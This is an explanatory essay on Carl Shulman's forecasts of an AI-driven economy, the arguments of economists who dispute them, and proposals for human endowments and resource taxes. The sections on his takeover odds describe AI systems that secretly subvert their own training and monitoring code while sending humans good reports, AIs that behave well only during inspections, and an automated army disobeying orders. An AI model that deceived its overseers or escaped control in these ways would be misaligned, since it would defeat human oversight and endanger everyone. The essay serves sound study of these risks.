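# Carl Shulman on an economy run by AI, and whether humans would still own it

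## Who Carl Shulman is and what he claims

Carl Shulman is a researcher who studies what would happen to the economy, governments and ordinary people if machines could do all the work that humans now do. He has written on his blog, *Reflective Disequilibrium*, and in papers with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, including *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, which is about how humans might live alongside machines that have moral claims. He gives the fullest account of his economic views in four long interviews published in 2023 and 2024. He argues there that AI and robots could take over nearly all production in a short time. He also argues that humans could stay wealthy and keep final authority if the machines have the goals people intend them to have, and if law and politics secure human claims early enough.

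Shulman is better known inside the field than outside it. In June 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, introduced him as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, one of the biggest funders of work on AI and its risks, and as a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Patel added that many earlier guests had told him a lot of their biggest ideas came from Shulman. In the introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the producers write that his work has greatly influenced how the leaders of AI development picture the world they are creating. Podcast hosts have reason to praise their guests, so a report by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, which models how fast AI could speed up its own development, is firmer evidence of Shulman's influence. By Shulman's account, it grew out of his earlier work,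 and he advised on it.

Patel published his conversation with Shulman in two parts in June 2023. The first covers how AI might accelerate AI research, how robots might then spread through the economy, and why training could leave AI systems with motives nobody wanted. The second, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, covers how AI systems could seize power, how likely that is, how people might detect deception, and the far future. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, published the other two interviews in June and July 2024. His first episode covers the economics of a world where AI does almost all the work, economists' objections, and the moral status of AI systems. His second is about government and society, including AI advice to governments and the danger of coups. The speakers in the 2024 episodes treat 2023 as the current year, so their views probably date from then.

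Shulman has since put money behind his forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought him in as director of research at Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that buys shares in companies likely to gain from AI and bets against those likely to fall behind, according to Goldman (2025), a profile of Aschenbrenner in *Fortune*. *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), a blog post on the fund's March 2026 regulatory filing, reports that he still had that title in the spring and owned at least 25% but less than 50% of the advisory firm. In July, after losses on AI-related stocks and pressure from its lenders, the fund sold its public shareholdings to a larger rival, Citadel, according to Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses*. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that by November the fund managed more than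 $10 billion, mostly in private investments, and Aschenbrenner was exploring a relaunch. That report does not mention Shulman, and his role since the spring is unconfirmed.

He therefore stands to gain if investors adopt his view, though he held it long before the fund existed. He told Patel that in the 2010s he and others had worked out which firms would benefit if the view proved right, including chipmakers and their suppliers. The fund's losses in July 2026 are poor evidence against his view, since a fund that trades with borrowed money can fail before a correct bet pays off. Shulman seems not to have restated or revised the argument at length in 2025 or 2026, so readers need to know when he gave his odds.

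### Four separate claims

The interviews contain four claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others:

1. AI that can do all human work is coming.
2. Such AI, together with robots, can copy itself fast, so that the whole stock of machines doubles within months.
3. Humans will probably avoid an AI takeover.
4. Humans can then keep their wealth and authority, if they make the arrangements early.

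Shulman is talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work humans can do, including research and management. As evidence that AGI is possible, he points to the human brain, which does this work on about 20 watts of power. He expects the upheaval to begin before AGI, though. AI systems with serious weaknesses are still cheap enough to run in thousands of copies, and once they raise the output of AI researchers by 50% or 100%, the next generation of AI arrives sooner and raises it again. People in the field call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion, and Shulman expects it to be far along by the time a system matches humans at everything.

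The claim about copying concerns only production. If computers, robots and factories can build more computers, robots and factories, output no longer depends on the number of human workers and can grow rapidly whoever directs the machines. When Patel remarked that AI would soon be using a great part of the energy the Sun sends to Earth, Shulman qualified this by saying that the user could be "an AI-civilization or it could be a human-AI civilization".

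In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control of civilisation against human wishes. The main defence is alignment, which means making an AI's motives match what its makers or society intend. In Shulman's central scenario for how alignment fails, AI systems that help write the software on their own servers plant flaws in it or exploit existing ones, and so secretly gain control of the programs that train and monitor them. Humans keep receiving good reports and build more chip factories, more robots and, if they distrust rival states, automated armies. The takeover itself may then consist of an army disobeying its government's order.

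If AI takes over, nobody's property is worth anything. A share certificate or a vote has force because courts, police and ultimately soldiers will back it, and after a takeover machines hold all those posts. Shulman says that most people today could not defend themselves against an army, but they can live safely because the people who run their legal institutions want to enforce their rights. So his promise of lasting human wealth and authority depends on there being no takeover, though the machine economy could grow even if there were one.

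Even if AI never takes over, that doesn't settle which people end up rich or in charge. Every AI could do exactly what its operators ask, but there may be few operators. Shulman points out that rulers have always had to draw their soldiers and police from a wider population and keep them content, and that a ruler who could set the loyalties of machines wouldn't need to. He mentions the possibility of a dictator who programs AI police to enforce the regime forever. Nearly all humans would then have lost their say without any AI rebelling. This is why his last claim depends on people making the arrangements early, while their consent still matters.

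### The odds he gives

In 2023 Shulman put the chance of an AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. In the 2000s he might have said 10%. He had expected people to have much more time to build movements and prepare, perhaps 40 or 50 years, but by 2023 he no longer did. He also told 80,000 Hours that if AI can broadly replace human workers, he expects each doubling of computing power to at least double the computer industry's revenue. Historically, each doubling has brought perhaps a fifth of a doubling in revenue.

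Other estimates range from far above Shulman's one in four to well below it. He took Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, to be at 95% or above. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave an AI disaster a chance of a few percent or less. Shulman recalled surveys in which close to half of AI researchers gave around a 10% chance to an outcome nearly as bad as human extinction. He told Patel that his own estimate was higher than the typical expert's, and that almost nobody else was using the detailed models behind it.

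His estimate is so far below Yudkowsky's mostly because of an argument about training. Developers train an AI by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to make highly rated outputs more likely. Suppose humans inspect only a thousand random samples of AI work out of billions. A police force that caught one crime in a million would deter nobody, but training on the inspected samples changes every copy of the AI in the next generation, so any misbehaviour common enough to turn up in them tends to disappear. Developers can also stage false opportunities for the AI to cheat or rebel, apparently undetected, and train against any misbehaviour they see.

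Hostile AI systems would then have to keep producing whatever humans rate highly until they revolted, including good plans for suppressing a robot revolt. Shulman thinks no human conspiracy has ever operated under such a constraint. Even if early systems turn out to have bad motives, people may therefore be able to get useful work from them before they can break out, such as work on methods for detecting deception directly from a network's internal activity.

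All this holds only while humans still control the servers and can judge what they see. Shulman concedes that an AI that could always tell an inspection from a real opportunity might behave well in every inspection and keep its plans. He replies that real systems, especially early ones, will not be perfect at this. If an AI knows which clues would convince it that an opportunity was real, researchers can train it to name those clues, then produce them artificially inside the network and watch what it does. In 2023 he said this research programme required methods nobody yet had.

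Anyone who accepts Shulman's case for a fast intelligence explosion and very fast growth has some reason to be more worried about an AI takeover. If a safety problem appears only in systems near human level, the next, stronger generation may be just a few months away. Competition makes this worse, because a company that is weeks ahead of its rivals can tell itself that they would take the same risks anyway. Shulman acknowledges the danger and calls the transition possibly the scariest period in human history. He wants governments to stop the race, and he thinks a delay of a year or two would be worth it to handle the transition better.

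Shulman's estimate counts as "takeover" only events such as the overthrow of the world's governments by force or trickery. It excludes futures in which humanity freely decides that AI systems are people too and shares its society with them, which he considers a good thing to aim at. It also excludes gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in work, government and culture, without any seizure of power. Several writers consider this the likelier danger. The remaining three in four or four in five therefore includes futures in which a dictator rules with loyal machines or humans slowly lose influence without anyone planning it, so it is not his probability that humans stay in charge.

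### Owning and controlling

Ownership is the legal claim to an asset and its income, while control is the ability to decide what happens to it. The same person often has both, but in a large company they are usually divided. Shareholders own the company and collect dividends, and the manager decides what it makes, whom it hires and what it buys. Shareholders have some control because they can vote to replace a manager who does badly. This works as long as they can tell what he is doing, enough of them act together, and a court will enforce the result. Otherwise, they may still receive dividends for years, but only because the manager chooses to pay them.

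Humans in an economy run by AI would be like shareholders whose manager is far more capable than they are. Patel said that people treat endangered species rather well, with protected habitats and laws against killing them, but he was not sure he wanted humanity to be the endangered species of the galaxy. Shulman answered that an aligned AI would have different motives from conservationists, who do not try to give wild animals what they want, such as food when they are hungry or help finding mates. It would act more like a lawyer, a financial adviser, or the legal guardian of someone who cannot manage their own affairs. He admits that guardians sometimes abuse their position, and thinks alignment is the solution to that problem.

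But he wants more for humans than a guardian's protection. His model for authority is a president who has the final say over science policy without understanding most of the sciences, and who relies on advisers who understand them and honestly try to carry out the president's intentions. Patel wondered whether it would be more like explaining to a chimpanzee its options in a negotiation. Shulman thought not, because humans can already understand the properties of a society that they care about, such as how crowded it is or how satisfied its members are. An honest AI could report on these even if humans could not understand how the society worked in detail. A person who cannot read a government computer program can still decide whether a lower risk of losing data is worth a higher energy bill.

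This is a good answer to the worry that humans would be too ignorant to give sensible instructions, but a weaker answer to the worry that nobody would have to follow them. A president's orders have force because officials, courts and soldiers accept the office, for reasons of their own. Honest advisers can explain the president's options, but they can't give those people reasons to accept the office.

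## How machines could come to run production

Shulman expects the change to start in AI research, with AI companies using AI to make better AI, and to reach factories later. This is because improved software can run immediately on every chip its owner already has, while a new chip design takes a few months to yield its first chips and doesn't improve existing ones.

Shulman told Patel that over one long period, the computing power a dollar buys rose a millionfold, or about twenty doublings, while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold, or about four. Each doubling of effort therefore went with four or five doublings of computing power. He argues that progress would accelerate if AI programs did the research. The number of human researchers grows slowly, but doubling the computing power would double the number of AI researchers, who could then increase computing power further.

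For software, he thinks each doubling of efficiency might take 25% to 35% more work than the one before. If the figure is 30% and the AI workforce has doubled in the meantime, the next doubling takes 65% as long (1.3 ÷ 2). In 2023 he gave a doubling time of eight months. From there, the next doublings would take about five months, then three and a half, then two. They would stop getting faster only if each one took at least twice as much work as the last.

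Shulman's figure is well below that threshold, but other estimates are less reassuring. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes estimates based on past research on algorithms. They suggest that, with the number of chips held constant, doubling research effort may less than double the quality of the software, though there is a good chance that it at least doubles it. Even if the loop accelerates, it ends when the software is as good as the hardware allows. Shulman thinks that by then AI would be far more capable than people, and the shortage would be of physical labor.

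### From headsets to robot factories

Patel suggested that existing robots might be too clumsy for much physical work. Shulman added that there were also too few, since manufacturers were making only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year. But there are billions of human hands, and most of them are idle for most of the working day. Even in an advanced factory, he said, workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to change. An AI could do that part by watching through a smartphone camera, and tell the worker through a headset what to do next. Untrained people, including office workers who had lost their jobs, could then do skilled construction work.

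In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar roughly estimate that at this stage AI guidance would double what each manual worker produces, better-run organisations would triple output, and a larger manual workforce would double it again. Together, these changes would raise physical output to about ten times today's level within a few years. The three factors are judgements, and errors in them multiply. If each were 1.5, output would rise a little more than threefold.

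Robots are the obvious thing for these workers to build, and car factories are the obvious place to build them. The car industry makes more than 60 million cars a year and takes in over $2 trillion, compared with tens of billions for the robot industry. Shulman says that producing the same weight in human-sized robots would yield a billion a year. The arithmetic works if a car weighs about 1.5 tonnes and a robot 90 kilograms. As a precedent, he cites the Second World War, when American manufacturers converted civilian plants to military production over several years without AI.

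Comparing robots with cars by weight makes robots look easier to build than they are, because a robot hand has far more small motors and sensors per kilogram than a car. Shulman assumed a price of about $50,000 for a good industrial robot, but some robots may be cheaper. According to AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. Whether such a robot could do a factory worker's job depends mostly on its software.

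If robot production then grew to ten times the size of today's car industry, factories would make 10 billion humanoid robots a year. The robots would soon outnumber people and would work around the clock, so human manual labor would hardly matter. Robots would build the next factories, and growth would depend on how quickly the whole system could copy itself.

### How fast the machines could double

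Shulman starts with payback time, which is how long a machine must run to produce as much money or energy as went into making it. In 2023 an H100, then a leading AI chip, cost about $30,000, and he thought it did roughly as many calculations per second as a human brain. With software good enough to do work that earns a skilled person $100 an hour, the chip would earn back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. A factory worker might earn $50,000 a year. A robot that did the same job 168 hours a week would produce about $210,000 worth of work a year, so a $50,000 robot would pay for itself in about three months.

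Both sums depend on today's wages, which would not last. If chips could do a lawyer's work, owners would keep adding chips until an hour of legal advice cost little more than the electricity and the wear on the chips. Shulman acknowledged to Patel that financial and physical returns would diverge, and that the physical return matters. That return depends on how much machine time, material and energy it takes to make another set of machines. Energy is the easiest of these to measure. The best solar panels already generate as much energy as it took to make them in under a year, and thin-film panels in equatorial deserts do so in about two-thirds of a year.

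Fast expansion makes all these figures worse, because a factory that normally runs for a decade has to earn back its cost almost at once. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, had about $70 billion of revenue in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment. To recover that $100 billion in one year on top of its usual revenue, it would have to charge nearly two and a half times as much. Even if the whole price of an AI chip rose in proportion, to about $75,000, the chip would still earn back its price in 750 hours, or about a month.

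Shulman estimates that doubling all of industry in a year could raise the capital cost of each robot tenfold. He expects mass production, better designs and the end of human wages to roughly offset that increase. From this, he estimates a doubling time for robots of under a year, falling to months.

A doubling time of about a year is the better-supported part of this estimate. Davidson and Hadshar reach the same figure assuming existing physical technology and AI that does all the mental work, though Davidson's earlier modelling grew out of Shulman's. Doubling within months requires technology that does not exist yet. For solar power, Shulman thinks a one-month doubling is attainable if panels improve by another factor of ten. Their price has already fallen from $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1, but the energy used to make them need not have fallen in step. Panels now take about two-thirds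 of a year to generate that energy. Cutting this time by a factor of ten would still use up most of the month, leaving almost no time to generate the energy needed to build new panel factories.

He also uses biology to argue that fast replication is possible. Some cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in 12 hours, and duckweed in a couple of days. Rob Wiblin objected in the 80,000 Hours interview that larger, more complex organisms reproduce more slowly. Shulman replied that this is largely because wild animals have to find food and each new human has to learn everything from scratch. Well-fed farm chickens grow very large in six weeks, and a trained AI can be copied whole. The comparison shows that physics allows fast replication, but it is weaker evidence about how fast an industry that depends on thousands of specialised parts could replicate.

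Chipmakers also expand slowly because they fear building plants just before a slump. In 2023 TSMC said that AI chips brought in 6% of its revenue and that it expected their share to reach the teens within five years. Shulman thought this forecast was too low. He argues that chipmakers would build much faster if demand were certain and returns were huge. Asked for odds, he said it was more likely than not that a transition broadly like this one would clearly begin within twenty years.

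### The energy ceiling

Growth on this scale would soon meet a physical limit. Humanity uses about 10 trillion watts, and about 200,000 trillion watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% of that sunlight would provide about a thousand times current use, or a little over a million watts per person. Nuclear power would not raise this limit much, because all the energy people use ends up as heat that the Earth must radiate into space. A thousandfold increase in energy use takes ten doublings, or two and a half years if each takes three months.

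If engineers could build machines that use as little power as the human brain (20 watts) and body (100 watts), a million watts per person would run 50,000 brain equivalents or 10,000 human-sized robots. Shulman values the mental work at more than $50 billion a year per person. At $100 an hour for all 8,760 hours in a year, one brain equivalent would earn $876,000, and 50,000 would earn about $44 billion. Shulman gets his higher figure by rounding $876,000 up to nearly a million. The dollar figure measures how much work machines could do, and nobody would be that rich in today's money. Shulman expects an hour of a lawyer's time to become tens of thousands of times cheaper relative to a piece of toast.

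The solar system beyond Earth has about 2 billion times as much solar energy and room to release heat as Earth does. At either limit, natural resources would hold back production, and more workers or machines would add little.

### Who would manage the firms

Shulman thinks management would be among the first jobs that people hand over to AI, because it pays so well. While chips are scarce, their owners will use them where an hour of work is worth the most, and in the United States the jobs that pay over $100 or even $1,000 an hour are mostly in management and technical professions. If an AI runs a company better than its chief executive, shareholders earn more by putting the AI in charge. Companies that don't may lose business to those that do, and eventually go bankrupt.

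Wiblin added a reason the change could be sudden. Human managers now slow the adoption of AI because they have to learn what it can do and reorganise work around it. Once an AI is the better manager, it can work out for itself how the firm should use AI.

If the law requires a human to make certain decisions, Shulman expects a person to sign whatever the AI proposes, as chief executives and politicians already sign documents their staff have written. If that person approves everything without understanding it, the AI makes the decisions and the human is only legally responsible. Humans can lose control this way even if the AI never disobeys. Taking the time to understand each proposal would lose the firm much of the speed that made AI management worth having. A strictly enforced rule that applied to every competitor would remove the disadvantage of being slow, at least within one country.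 But Shulman argues that the more such a rule costs businesses, the harder they will push to have it relaxed.

This argument holds only if AI-run firms do better than firms with human managers, both on routine decisions and over years of lawsuits, fraud and changing markets. Otherwise, competition will favour keeping human managers.

### What economists object to

According to Shulman, most economists see almost no chance that growth will accelerate even as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution. Their main reason is the Baumol effect, in which the parts of an economy that improve slowly take up a growing share of it and hold back overall growth. Farming, the standard example, became so productive that it is now a small part of the economy, so making food even cheaper would add little.

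Shulman thinks many economists who raise the Baumol effect picture an AI that can't manage, sell or handle objects. If AI and robots can do every job, no sector is left where productivity grows slowly. Even if some tasks still need humans, he says, the gains could be enormous, since people are hundreds of times richer than before the Industrial Revolution even though the Baumol effect was at work throughout.

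Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, tested how severe the effect would have to be. Their result depends on the share of tasks that only humans can do, *f*, and on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If machines can do unlimited amounts of everything else, and the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of (1/*f*)^(1/(1−σ)). The table gives the results.

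| Share of tasks only humans can do | σ = 0.83 (easy to substitute) | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.33 (hard to substitute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 million times | 36,000 times | 89 times |
| 10% | 1 million times | 3,200 times | 32 times |
| 25% | 4,100 times | 128 times | 8 times |

Output rises eightfold even in the bottom right corner, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider pessimistic. They define explosive growth as more than 30% a year, so an eightfold rise qualifies only if it happens within about eight years. Spread over forty years, it comes to about 5% a year.

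They also modelled an economy with no new technology, in which people keep building AI workers. At 2023 chip prices, they put the cost of a human-equivalent AI worker at about $15,000, and found that growth would pass 30% if the economy saved at least a fifth of its output, as some Western countries have done. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots, and its result does not hold at those prices if matching a brain takes ten times more computation than they assumed.

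Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work. Shulman recommends their paper, and it answers many quick dismissals of the idea. But growth of 30% a year doubles the economy every two years and eight months, so the paper offers little support for doublings within months. It also isn't wholly independent of Shulman, because he commented on it and Open Philanthropy, which he advised, supported it.

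The most detailed recent dissent is *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026). They call the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links", and set σ at 0.3. With that value, output would rise by only 18% if AI became infinitely productive at all the mental work people now do, which they take to be a third of the economy.

That figure is so low partly because the calculation holds everything else fixed, so displaced office workers do not take up other work. If they did, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, the gain would be nearly 80%. Assuming that they do seems better for a one-off estimate, because more people could do the tasks that Jones and Tonetti say are likely to stay human for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or sitting up with a confused dementia patient.

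Their simulations of the future do let workers move. If automation continues at its historical pace across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. The authors call the numbers preliminary. They used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a step they describe as heroic.

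Although their forecasts differ from Shulman's, Jones and Tonetti also find that growth explodes once machines can do every task. They calculate that 87% of the growth in American business productivity since 1950 would have disappeared if machines had been confined to the tasks they did in 1950. They disagree with Shulman about how soon machines will take over the last tasks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

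Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that an ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Shulman, much like Jones, explains this by saying that computers did a few tasks extremely well while everything else lagged. He adds that until recently all the world's chips together did far less computing than human brains. He expects AI to be different because it could improve at every task together, as a larger population does. Estimates based on past machines cannot test this, since none of those machines could learn a new job. They also cannot rule out that AI will remain excellent at some tasks and unreliable at others for a long time, in which case Jones and Tonetti's slower path is the better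 guide.

Humans might keep doing some tasks because customers prefer it. Shulman gives the example of nannies. A robot nanny could stay awake all night, know some medicine and draw on experience with millions of children. If incomes were roughly equal, a parent who wanted a human nanny would have to work about an hour to pay for each hour of care, and Shulman doubts that many would. Erdil and Besiroglu think tasks that people value only when a human does them could realistically make up 5% to 10% of the economy, which would still leave room for output to grow more than a thousandfold.

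Shulman takes more seriously the possibility that some step in production can't be sped up, just as a pregnancy can't. Growing a crystal or running an experiment might be such a step. He has found none that would stop fast growth, and he expects simulations and parallel experiments to get around most delays, but he invites people to suggest candidates. One candidate from his own account is the few months it takes to get the first chips from a new design. Expansion can continue while those chips are in production, but a delay about as long as the doubling time would slow it considerably.

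Governments could also forbid much of this. Shulman replies that one willing country would be enough. If the United States held back, the United Arab Emirates could allow the factories and multiply its income a hundredfold, and rival powers would fear falling behind militarily. He contrasts this with nuclear power, which gave France somewhat cheaper electricity but did not force other countries to follow. Erdil and Besiroglu point to Britain, which tried and failed to stop skilled workers and textile machinery from leaving the country.

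However, chips are harder to smuggle in quantity than the plans for a spinning machine. TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. A country that wanted to become a haven would need chips or machines from firms that a few governments can control, at least until it could make its own. Shulman accepts that the great powers might agree to slow down, but doubts that they would give up most of the growth.

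## How humans could keep wealth and authority

In the economy Shulman describes, most human wealth cannot come from wages, because machines do nearly every job better and more cheaply. People could instead receive dividends from the companies that own the machines. Shulman emphasizes resource income more, which comes from owning things in fixed supply, such as land, sunlight, minerals or permits to release heat. Robots can build more robots and cheaper factories, which lowers the value of old factories, but they can't increase the supply of sunlight. He therefore expects existing capital to lose value relative to natural resources as the economy nears its physical limits. Governments decide who may use many of those resources, so a citizen who owns no shares could still have a claim on them.

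Governments already take and spend a noticeable share of national output, about half in some countries. If output rises a hundredfold and that share stays the same, they will have a hundred times as much to hand out. Rob Wiblin suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that 1% of world output might be enough for everyone to live in luxury. In an economy a hundred times larger, 1% equals everything the world produces today, and dividing it equally would give each person today's average world income. That is more than most people have now, but luxury would take a larger share or a larger economy.

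Taxes on wages and investment tend to make people work and invest less, because they keep less of what they earn. Shulman points out that a government could raise money while avoiding most of this effect by auctioning natural resources. Suppose it auctions the right to use a stretch of desert where a solar company could earn $10 million after paying its other costs. The company will bid up to nearly $10 million. If it wins, it will install the same panels it would have installed on free land, and charging for the desert doesn't reduce the amount of land available.

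Shulman imagines a person who could earn $500,000 a year by working, or receive $100 million a year as a share of the revenue from land and other resources. He thinks that in a democracy, a vote between the two "would not be a close call". The figures are illustrative. American output is now about $90,000 per person, and it would have to be more than a thousand times higher to pay everyone $100 million.

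Countries have unequal amounts of land per person. Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre, while Australia and Canada have two or three. Shulman expects this inequality to matter less than it seems, because most of the Earth's resources lie in international waters and because heat, like carbon dioxide, is a problem for the whole planet. If heat limits production, governments could agree on permits and divide them by population, by past economic contribution or by some mixture. They could also divide resources in space. No such agreement exists yet, so this part of his case depends on future treaties.

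Norway and Alaska share their oil income fairly broadly, while in some countries a narrow elite steals much of it and often hides it in secret bank accounts. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which fits Shulman's view that the arrangements should be in place before the wealth arrives.

Shulman is much less confident about dictatorships. Once loyal machines had replaced soldiers, workers and taxpayers, only the ruler's intentions and pressure from abroad would protect people from robbery, or even torture and murder. He puts some hope in emigration, since a brutal regime might lose little by letting people leave and other countries would be very rich. But emigration protects people only if their government lets them leave and another country admits them.

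### Inequality among human owners

Taxes on natural resources may also raise little at first. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, put the share of world income that goes to natural resources at about 5%. Philip Trammell is an economist at Stanford, and Patel is the podcaster who interviewed Shulman. They expect the share to approach 100% once solar panels and robot factories fill the planet, but think it may stay low for a long time before that. A resource tax cannot take more than the resources earn, so until the share rises, even a perfect one would raise only about 5% of world income.

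In an economy a hundred times larger, 5% of output is five times everything the world produces today, and dividing it equally would end poverty. The other 95% would go mostly to the owners of machines. How long this lasts depends on how fast the economy grows. A thousandfold expansion takes ten years if output doubles every year, but 26 years if it grows 30% a year. In that time, the owners could use their money to gain political influence and keep resource taxes low.

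Few people would own much of an AI-run economy. In the United States, the wealthiest 1% hold 54% of the public shares that households own, and the poorer half hold 1%. About 42% of Americans own no shares at all. Poorer families hold much of their wealth in their homes, and Trammell and Patel point out that a cheap house contributes nothing to making computers or robots. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, so ordinary savers cannot easily invest in them.

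In the past, this kind of inequality partly corrected itself. Adding machines raised wages by making each worker more useful, and lowered the return on capital by making each additional machine less useful. Trammell and Patel argue that this correction stops once machines can fully replace workers. Those who save the most and earn the best returns would then keep pulling further ahead, as would their heirs. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to give their workers better equipment.

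Trammell and Patel mainly propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, with high taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones, perhaps including a payment to every newborn. They think redistribution will be easier in one respect, as long as democracy lasts, because the state will no longer need to reward hard work. But capital can move to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. If capital earns 100%, this takes a year at most. The tax would therefore have to be global, or nearly so. When Patel shared the essay, he admitted that he and Trammell saw no obvious solution.

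In January 2026 they added a note about a flat tax on consumption, with the state paying the revenue back to everyone in equal amounts. The tax would not discourage saving, because it takes the same share of spending now or later. Everyone would get an income from the machine economy, but ownership would keep getting more concentrated. They also mention a 2025 proposal by Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few giant companies, or even one. The state would regulate them like utilities, and anyone could buy shares. That would help people with savings, but not the many who have none.

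The economist Brian Albrecht complains in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) that the essay's argument is easy to lose among so many separate issues, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who actually pays a tax. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Dos Capital* that the essay relies on unstated assumptions that are unlikely to hold. He lists among its premises a stable world in which people can pass their wealth to their descendants.

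Shulman does not take that stability for granted, and much of his case is about how to create it. He wants everyone to be rich, whereas Trammell and Patel want to limit inequality. Someone with $100 million a year might not mind that a neighbour has a thousand times more, but it would matter a great deal if the neighbour could buy control of the government that pays the $100 million.

### Why an equal basic income would fail

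Shulman expects vast numbers of AIs to have desires of their own, and many to have lives that can go well or badly. A fair-minded society might then want to pay them the same basic income as humans, but he thinks this would ruin humans financially.

Suppose resource revenue gives each of 10 billion people $100 million a year. If a trillion AIs also receive equal shares, each share falls to about $990,000. People could live very well on that. But AIs can spend their income on copying themselves, and the ones that do will soon make up most of the population. If every AI makes a thousand copies, and every copy does the same, after three rounds there are a billion trillion AIs and each share is about a tenth of a cent a year. The AIs keep copying themselves until the payment barely covers the cost of running the cheapest AI that qualifies for it, which is far less than a human needs to stay alive.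 Shulman told Patel that this would happen almost immediately.

Paying according to benefit would not help, because money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep an AI alive for a year, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. If each AI also had a vote, AIs would soon be an enormous majority and could rewrite the tax and property laws. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that the paper conflates the idea that a single AI could benefit more from resources than any human with the idea that AIs could outnumber humans. The distinction matters for ethics, but enough AIs would exhaust a basic income even if each benefited no more than a human.

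Shulman and Bostrom argue that society could limit copying without treating AIs as inferior. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely restrict that too, perhaps by requiring parents to set aside enough money for each child first. A person who made copies of himself might have to share his vote with them. Shulman suggested to Patel a similar rule, requiring anyone who creates a new mind to give it a minimum amount of wealth. He acknowledged that such a rule could prevent the creation of minds that would have lived far better than people do today.

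### An endowment that has to last

Shulman's alternative to an equal basic income is to give the existing human population pensions or an endowment that later governments cannot tax away. Each person's wealth would then stay the same however many AIs came into existence.

The endowment could be a tiny share of total resources. Shulman and Bostrom consider a future in which AIs gain far more well-being from resources than humans do. In it, AIs receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive 0.01%, which is almost as good for the AIs as having everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that ordinary humans might also find this at least 90% as good as having everything, because the total would be so large. By Shulman's estimate of the energy available in the solar system, 0.01% of it would be about 200,000 times as much as people could use on Earth.

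Protecting an endowment conflicts to some extent with the way people would acquire it. A government needs strong powers to collect resource income for its citizens, but later governments could use those powers to take the endowment back. A constitution could forbid this, but it would have to hold for what AIs would experience as a very long time. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a human does a million years' worth of human thinking in one calendar year.

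Suppose people want a 99% chance that their endowment survives one calendar year, during which a million subjective years pass. If every subjective year carries the same independent risk *p*, then (1 − *p*)^1,000,000 must equal 0.99, so *p* is about one in 100 million. For 99% safety over a century, *p* would have to be about one in 10 billion. For comparison, the American constitution has lasted less than 250 years.

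This calculation probably exaggerates the difficulty. Moving an army or building a factory takes time however fast the AIs in charge think, so some dangers depend more on calendar time than on the speed of thought. The risks are also not independent, since an arrangement that survives its first disputes may become harder to overturn. But lobbying, plotting and finding loopholes are mostly mental work, and fast AIs could do a great deal of it in a year.

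Shulman's solution depends on alignment as much as on law, because it requires AIs that want the arrangement to last. People would design the first ones to want humans to survive despite the expense, and to want to keep later institutions from turning against people. AI advisers could also forecast which arrangements would fail before anyone adopted them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that AIs with these motives could form a supermajority of the population and pass the motives on to the new AIs they design. They compare humans in this future to minorities that societies already protect at high cost, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

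### AIs as property

Building AIs to want what suits humans also raises a moral problem. The law now treats AIs as property, which Shulman calls "a scary default to have". If AIs have interests that matter morally, humans would own a population of thinking beings far larger than their own. He and Bostrom propose, as minimum standards, that nobody should force AIs to work against their will or create AIs that wish they had never existed.

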